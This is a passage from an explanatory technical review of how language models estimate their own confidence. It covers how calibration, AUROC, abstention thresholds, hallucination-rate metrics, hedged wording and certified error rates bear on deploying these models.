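Confidence that follows consistency is still useful, since it had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on new medical topics. But a developer who tests a trained model only on questions like its training questions will overestimate how well it recognizes repeated errors. The experiment covered small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so results may differ for larger models or open-ended answers.

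### Training models to judge what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to say whether they know an answer. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Their training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes, scores each copy, and moves the original toward the copies with the highest scores.

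A copy earned two points for a correct answer with a "yes", one point for any answer with a "no", and nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes". The researchers made the reward depend on correctness too because a model rewarded only for judging itself accurately could get a perfect score by answering everything wrong and always saying "no".

They measured the result with *d′*, calculated here from how often correct answers came with a "yes" and how often wrong answers did.

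| Model | *d′* before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 / 0.93 | 42.9% / 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 / 1.02 | 35.7% / 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 / 0.94 | 50.4% / 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 / 0.92 | 46.5% / 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 / 0.89 | 53.7% / 55.6% |

Higher accuracy can raise *d′*, but it can't explain the improvement in the smallest Qwen model, whose accuracy fell slightly. Using *d′* also avoids rewarding a model for saying "yes" to everything. Gemini 3 Flash's self-assessments matched the correctness of its answers 90.7% of the time, but always saying "yes" would have matched 92.7% of the time, because the model got that share of the questions right. Its *d′* was 0.68, lower than that of any of the trained small models.

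To test for familiarity, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts, then trained it to judge its knowledge using only ordinary trivia. The model also became better at judging whether it knew the invented facts. It can't have learned this from which real-world topics it usually gets right, but it could have learned to detect how strongly it favors an answer, which also works on new topics. The experiment therefore fits the results of Yax and colleagues and doesn't show that training exposes repeated errors.

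### A failed plan and a later rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a useful percentage. Cacioli publicly registered the plan beforehand, including the results that would end the project. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it was trained to state for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

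The plan limited training to the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on wrong answers. Nearly all of these examples had a high confidence target, so the model saw almost no examples of when to state low confidence. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, this result meant stopping.

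In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli trained the model again on all 2,000 questions, and this time the AUROC rose to 0.774. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same answers but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement came from matching the targets to the right questions, not from practice at writing percentages.

The rescued model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 5%. Of the answers at 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those at 5%, 22.3% were right. Its confidence had become much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the percentages were still inaccurate. Accuracy also stayed low, at 49.7%. Training on wrong answers can't be the main reason for the low accuracy, because accuracy had fallen just as far in the first attempt, which didn't train on wrong answers.

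The title is somewhat misleading about what the model learned. Cacioli describes the targets as self-consistency, but they count correct answers. A model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would be perfectly consistent, but its target would be 5%. The same count had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, but nobody could calculate it for a user's question without knowing the correct answer.

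On multiple-choice exam questions, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose less, from 0.535 to 0.616. Measured accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the training had also changed how the model wrote its answers. The shuffled control is not a useful comparison here because the program could parse only 66 of its 498 replies. The improvement from training is promising, but it needs to be repeated before the method can be considered reliable.

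### Do models recognize their own errors?

The strongest evidence that confidence scores can reflect more than a question's difficulty comes from tests that hold difficulty constant. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two cities had more people, and measured confidence as the difference between the raw scores of the two options. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger difference meant a higher chance of being right even among pairs with a similar population ratio, so the score contained information about the particular answer, beyond how hard the comparison was.

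A model can also act on such information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) shifted the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift toward high confidence. This is direct evidence that the signal affects behavior, but the model didn't choose well which questions to decline. When it answered only a third of them, 59.2% of its answers were right, compared with 53.7% when it answered nearly all.

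GPT-4o also chose which questions to decline less well than its confidence scores would have allowed. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for its token probabilities on a separate set of questions. If the scores for right and wrong answers form bell curves with equal spread, declining the same number of questions, but choosing those with the lowest token probabilities, would have given an accuracy above 90%.

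Asking a model to check its answer has a similar limit. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. The model output "yes" for 98% of the correct answers and 68% of the wrong ones. A "yes" therefore did little to rule out an error, though a "no" was a good warning, since more than 80% of the answers the model rejected were wrong.

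The activations contained more information than these replies. Among wrong answers that the model later changed, a probe on the activations predicted which changes would be correct with an AUROC of 0.614. Stated confidence and token probabilities together scored 0.475, no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has some information about which errors it can fix. Still, 0.614 is low, and a second attempt at every question raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 79.2%.

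*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) finds two sources of information about whether an answer is true. The information comes mostly from the link between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and mostly from patterns in the answer itself when the fact is obscure.

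These findings are compatible if models can often detect that they have no firm answer but have much more trouble detecting that a firm answer is false. A false statement that appeared often in the training data may leave the same internal traces as a true one. Finding such errors requires comparing the answer with an outside source, or at least with another model that doesn't share the mistake.

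## Choosing measures and thresholds for deployment

A confidence score that fails to flag a model's repeated errors may still flag many of its other errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how people will use the score, and each use needs a different measurement.

| Decision | What to measure | Why AUROC or ECE alone is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model or prompt | The error rate at each level of coverage on the same questions, or the total score at realistic costs | AUROC ignores how many answers are right, and two curves can cross |
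| Setting a threshold for withholding answers or sending them to a person | Accuracy at each confidence level, compared with the costs of an error and of silence | AUROC gives no threshold, and a low ECE can hide a large gap at the one that matters |
| Showing a percentage to a user | Accuracy at each percentage and for each kind of question, and how readers respond to it | Overconfidence on one kind of question can cancel out underconfidence on another |
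| Certifying a maximum error rate | A lower limit on the accuracy of accepted answers that allows for chance | Neither measure sets such a limit |
| Watching for drift (changes in the questions or the model over time) | The share of answers above the threshold, and the error rate in a random sample of them | Both measures describe the old test data |

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and silence earns 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

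*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

The expected value of answering is above zero when *p*, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. If the harm equals the benefit, the model should answer whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. If the harm is five times the benefit, it should answer only when that probability is above 5/6, or 83.3%.

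When *k* is 5, accepting a group of answers adds points only if more than 83.3% of them are right. System A's answers at 99% confidence are right 93.8% of the time, and accepting only those earns 300 − 5 × 20 = 200 points. Its answers at 90% confidence are right only 80.6% of the time, so accepting them too changes the total by 250 − 5 × 60 = −50, leaving 150. Someone who trusted the stated 90% would accept them because it is above the threshold.

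| Cost of a wrong answer (*k*) | Probability needed | Best rule, using measured accuracy | Points | Rule from the stated percentages | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | Accept 70% and above | 520 | Accept 70% and above | 520 |
| 2 | 66.7% | Accept 90% and above | 390 | Accept 70% and above | 360 |
| 5 | 83.3% | Accept 99% only | 200 | Accept 90% and above | 150 |
| 20 | 95.2% | Accept nothing | 0 | Accept 99% only | −100 |

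Calibration matters when someone uses the model's stated confidence values to set a threshold. If the threshold instead depends on how many answers people can check, only the order of those values matters.

Brom gives the same rule for software that either acts on a model's decision or sends it to a person. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review, the software should act alone only when the probability that the decision is right is above 1 − 1/10, or 90%. This matches a *k* of 9, where silence scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 10 points less.

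With this 90% threshold, Jev's combined loss from reviews and errors on the Portuguese voice-assistant requests was equivalent to 0.248 reviews per request. Reviewing every request would give a loss of exactly 1. The multilingual version of Laya had a loss of 0.99 with its original probabilities, which saved almost nothing, and 0.79 after Brom recalibrated it with temperature scaling. When an error counted as much as 100 reviews, Laya's loss was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, so reviewing every request would have been better in both cases.

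A developer could skip calibration and choose whichever threshold costs least on a set of graded answers. This worked slightly better for Jev, with a cost of 0.234 reviews per request. But when errors are very expensive, the choice can depend on a handful of them. At the 100-to-1 ratio, the threshold chosen this way for a further-trained version of Laya cost 0.90 on new requests, compared with 0.59 for the threshold from the formula.

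Standard performance scores can also lead to a poor threshold. F1, for example, ignores the wrong answers that a system correctly sends for review. The threshold with the best F1 let Jev act on 97.2% of requests, with 39 errors per 1,000 requests. If each error counts as ten reviews, the errors and reviews together come to about 0.42 reviews per request, well above the 0.248 from the cost formula.

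### How many answers a lower error rate costs

A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among accepted answers against coverage, the share of questions answered. System A's curve has four points.

| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 32% | 6.3% | 60% |
| 90% | 63% | 12.7% | 27% |
| 70% | 84% | 19.0% | 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |

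With coverage on the horizontal axis, the curve is flat at 6.3% up to 32% coverage, because System A's most confident answers are all tied and a user could only pick among them at random. It then rises to 25% at full coverage. The curve isn't straight between thresholds. For example, accepting all the answers at 99% and a random half of those at 90% gives 47.5% coverage and an error rate of 10.5%, while a straight line would give 9.5%. Scores with no information would produce a flat line at 25%. System B, whose ROC curve crosses System A's, starts at 1.6% but reaches 16.7% at 54% coverage.

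Yona and colleagues call the share of correct answers lost this way a "utility tax". In their simulation, the tax was 52% at an AUROC of 0.71, about 28% at 0.85, and below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

The simulation by Yona and colleagues aimed to cut errors from 25% to 5% of all questions, including those the model leaves unanswered. At an AUROC of 0.71, the model would answer 41 of every 100 questions, 36 correctly and 5 wrongly, so about 12% of its answers would be wrong. Cutting errors to 5% of the answers it gives is a much stricter target. With the simulation's score distributions, it would require withholding about 97% of the correct answers, though this figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of those distributions at very high confidence.

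System A would have to withhold 43% of its correct answers to make errors on only 5% of all questions. No threshold would lower its error rate among accepted answers to 5%, because even its most confident answers are wrong 6.3% of the time.

### One threshold, three tasks

The same threshold can give very different results on different tasks. In November 2026, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu) tested Jev on judging text in up to 47 language varieties. One task was to decide whether a proposed answer to an exam question was correct, another was to choose the better of two responses, and a third was to rate a response from 1 to 5. Human ratings served as the answer key for the last two.

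| Minimum probability | Checking answers: accuracy / coverage | Choosing the better response | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% / 100% | 74.6% / 100% | 35.9% / 100% |
| 0.70 | 94.9% / 81.7% | 78.7% / 82.1% | 46.9% / 30.5% |
| 0.90 | 98.5% / 47.0% | 84.0% / 53.1% | 62.9% / 3.8% |
| 0.95 | 99.2% / 28.0% | 86.7% / 38.2% | 69.3% / 1.7% |

Judgments with a probability of 0.95 or more were wrong less than 1% of the time for checking answers and about 31% of the time for ratings. The AUROCs were 0.839 for checking answers, 0.682 for choosing a response and 0.599 for ratings. Even for checking answers, a threshold of 0.90 withheld about 48% of the correct judgments.

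When a model withholds a judgment, a person or another model still has to make it. Liu and colleagues sent roughly the least confident tenth of Jev's judgments to GPT-6.1, which costs 31 to 61 times as much per judgment. For checking answers, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7%, compared with 90.2% when they sent the same number of randomly chosen judgments. For choosing between responses, accuracy didn't improve, because GPT-6.1 was less accurate than Jev on that task overall. Human reviewers can also be wrong, but the threshold formula for human review assumes that they are always right.

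### Why a hallucination rate is only one point

Public comparisons of models often report a single *hallucination rate*. A well-known example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), in which the AI testing company Artificial Analysis asks models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics and lets them decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an incorrect one loses 1 and declining earns 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). These are the threshold rule's payoffs with *k* = 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

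Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that when the model fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one half the time. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers are wrong.

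System A could have almost any hallucination rate, depending on its threshold.

| Threshold | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 30% | 2% | 3% | 28 |
| 90% | 55% | 8% | 18% | 47 |
| 70% | 68% | 16% | 50% | 52 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 100% | 50 |

The model's knowledge and confidence scores are the same in every row. Someone comparing a rate of 3% with one of 50% could easily think they came from two very different models. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that led on neither accuracy nor net score.

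Large models also differ in how readily they answer. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores of 42 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon got 50% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 15%, and Astra got 63% right with a rate of 51%. That means Argon answered about 58% of the questions and got 13% of those answers wrong, while Astra answered about 82% and got 23% wrong. Argon got fewer questions right than Google's much weaker Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 55% right. One plausible reason is that Argon declined some questions it could have answered correctly.

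Which model is best depends on the penalty for an error. The following table shows results on version 1.1, including those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), with missing figures calculated from the published ones. The last three columns give the points per 100 questions at different penalties.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | *k* = 0.2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 9 |
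|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 64 | 46 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 62 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 57 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

A different model scores best at each penalty for wrong answers. The last column is somewhat unfair to the two Claude models, because they might answer fewer questions if the prompt warned that errors were heavily penalized. With only one result per model, we can't tell how well such a warning would work.

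These figures allow a rough check on whether Carbon is only more cautious than Opus. To match Carbon by declining more questions, Opus would have to withhold about 73% of its wrong answers and only 11% of its correct ones. If the confidence scores for its correct and wrong answers followed two bell curves with equal spread, this would require an AUROC of about 0.90. Most results that Yona and colleagues reviewed were between 0.70 and 0.85, so Carbon's advantage probably comes from more than caution. Carbon may be able to answer more of the questions correctly, or its confidence may separate correct answers from wrong ones better than Opus's does.

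Comparing hallucination rates between versions of a test is also risky. Argon's rate was 15% on the first version and 4% on version 1.1, for which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve and judging a new method by how many correct answers it gives at the same error rate. Otherwise, a developer could claim to have reduced hallucinations by only making the model decline to answer more often.

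### Expressing doubt instead of staying silent

Yona and colleagues propose that models give uncertain answers but word them with suitable doubt, so that users don't lose the correct ones. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge doesn't count as one. By that definition, a model could eliminate hallucinations by hedging everything. They recognize that this would be useless and ask for *faithful* uncertainty, in which the wording matches the model's confidence in each answer.

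Researchers measure faithfulness by comparing a model's confidence in a claim with how likely the claim sounds. Confidence is the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. A language model estimates how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by its wording. The score is 1 minus the difference between the two. If four of ten repeated answers contradict a claim, its confidence is 0.6. A flat statement that readers would take as certain then scores 0.6, and a hedged one that they would take as 70% likely scores 0.9. When the average gives each confidence level equal weight, a score of 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to confidence. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7.

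The threshold rule can be used to test whether hedging is better than silence. Suppose a hedge reduces the value of a right answer from 1 to *r* and the cost of a wrong one from *k* to *hk*. The answer is then worth giving when its probability of being right is above

*hk* / (*r* + *hk*).

If readers discount every hedged answer by half, *r* and *h* are both 0.5 and the threshold doesn't change. Hedging lowers the threshold only if it reduces the harm of errors by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of correct answers. This could happen if readers check hedged answers before acting on them.

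Suppose *k* is 5 and a hedge preserves 80% of the value of a right answer but removes 80% of the harm of a wrong one. The threshold for answering then falls from 83.3% to 55.6%. System A should hedge its answers at 90% and 70% confidence, which adds 164 points to the 200 from its plain answers at 99%, so the proposal can recover much of what withholding would lose. System A should still withhold its answers at 50%, because only 43.8% of them are right.

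One objection to hedging is that people prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a hedge can be limited to the doubtful part, such as one date in a long reply. A more serious limitation is that faithful wording reflects how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the faithful wording is fully confident.

### What readers infer from the wording

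The benefit of hedging also depends on how readers interpret it, since they usually see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared what the models' internal scores revealed with what 301 people could infer from the text. Each participant read a model's explanations of its answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The internal scores were token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia.

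| Model | Questions | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers of the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The gap in AUROC may be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the published formula gives ties no credit. If the researchers used that formula, people who often gave the same round number would get a lower AUROC. The models are also old, and the researchers chose questions spread across the range of confidence, which makes it easier for a model's scores to separate right answers from wrong ones.

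In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' estimates rose and fell with the wording as intended, but the longest explanations, with medians of 64 to 115 words, also produced higher estimates than the short ones. The long explanations didn't help readers find errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. A developer who adds detail to an uncertain answer may therefore undo the effect of the hedge.

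Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that matched its wording to its confidence by keeping only the cases where the two already agreed. Readers' estimates became better calibrated, and their AUROC rose for all three models. This supports the idea behind faithful uncertainty.

Although matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A hedge is most useful to someone who can look the answer up, ask an expert or put off the decision.

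### Certifying a maximum error rate

A company may need to promise that, for example, at least 99% of the answers it accepts automatically are right. Brom found that true accuracy often falls short of the target when the company chooses its threshold the obvious way, by grading a sample and using the lowest threshold at which measured accuracy reaches 99%. Measured accuracy only just reaches the target at that threshold, so true accuracy is usually close to the target too, and is below it about half the time.

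*Learn then Test*, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, is stricter. It starts at the highest threshold that has enough answers to pass if all of them are correct. It then computes the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if true accuracy were exactly at the target. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method tests the next one down. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

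Suppose a company wants 85% accuracy from System A. Of the 630 answers at 90% confidence or above, 550 (87.3%) are right, so the simple method would accept all 630. But if true accuracy were 85%, a result at least this good would occur about 6% of the time. Learn then Test would therefore accept only the answers at 99% confidence, reducing coverage from 63% to 32%.

To compare the methods, Brom treated 2,000 graded requests as the whole population, repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 to set the threshold, and checked whether the accepted answers in the full set met the target.

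| Model and language | Target | Simple method: misses target / accepted per 1,000 | Learn then Test: misses target / accepted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95% | 41.6% / 993 | 2.9% / 974 |
| Jev, Portuguese | 99% | 38.6% / 848 | 1.4% / 338 |
| Laya multilingual with further training, Portuguese | 99% | 40.8% / 953 | 1.9% / 851 |
| Laya typed-decisions, English | 99% | 53.4% / 631 | 1.2% / 214 |

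In 147 of 190 such evaluations, the simple method missed the target clearly more than 5% of the time, while Learn then Test did so in none of them. The guarantee reduces the number of accepted answers, by an amount that varies greatly. For Jev, the reduction was small at a target of 95%, but at 99% the average number of accepted answers fell by more than half, partly because it takes many graded answers to support an accuracy of 99%.

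The guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the graded ones. Brom tried the stricter kind of method, including Learn then Test, on two further sets of about 3,000 requests. The accepted answers missed the target in two of six cases.

### When the questions change

Thresholds become less reliable as inputs differ more from the data used to set them. A threshold that Brom set for Jev on English requests met a 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language versions. Ordinary typing mistakes also made a threshold set on clean text miss its target, and a single typo could change a decision that had a probability of 0.9999. Liu and colleagues found that 8.3% of Jev's judgments changed from rejecting a wrong answer in English to accepting it in languages with little training data, compared with 1.9% in widely used languages. A threshold set on all languages together would hide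 this difference.

Brom also preregistered a test of whether automatic retraining would help when requests changed over time, and the results did not show that it did. Where the change had made the model worse, rechecking the threshold on each new batch of data kept accuracy on target more often. That comparison was not preregistered, so it needs repeating.

The share of answers above the threshold is easy to monitor because it requires no grading. A sudden fall suggests that the questions have become harder or less familiar. But accuracy can fall while confidence hardly changes, as happened with GPT-4.1-mini on the altered medical questions. Accuracy at a given confidence level can also fall because the base rate has fallen.

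People therefore need to keep grading a random sample of the accepted answers. In the experiment on changing requests, Brom sampled 5%. If System A accepts only answers at 99% confidence, sampling 5% of them yields 16 grades for every 1,000 questions. Among 200 graded answers, we would expect 12 or 13 errors at the original error rate and 25 if that rate had doubled, a difference large enough to notice. But collecting 200 grades would take 12,500 questions, so a service with few users would have to grade a larger share.
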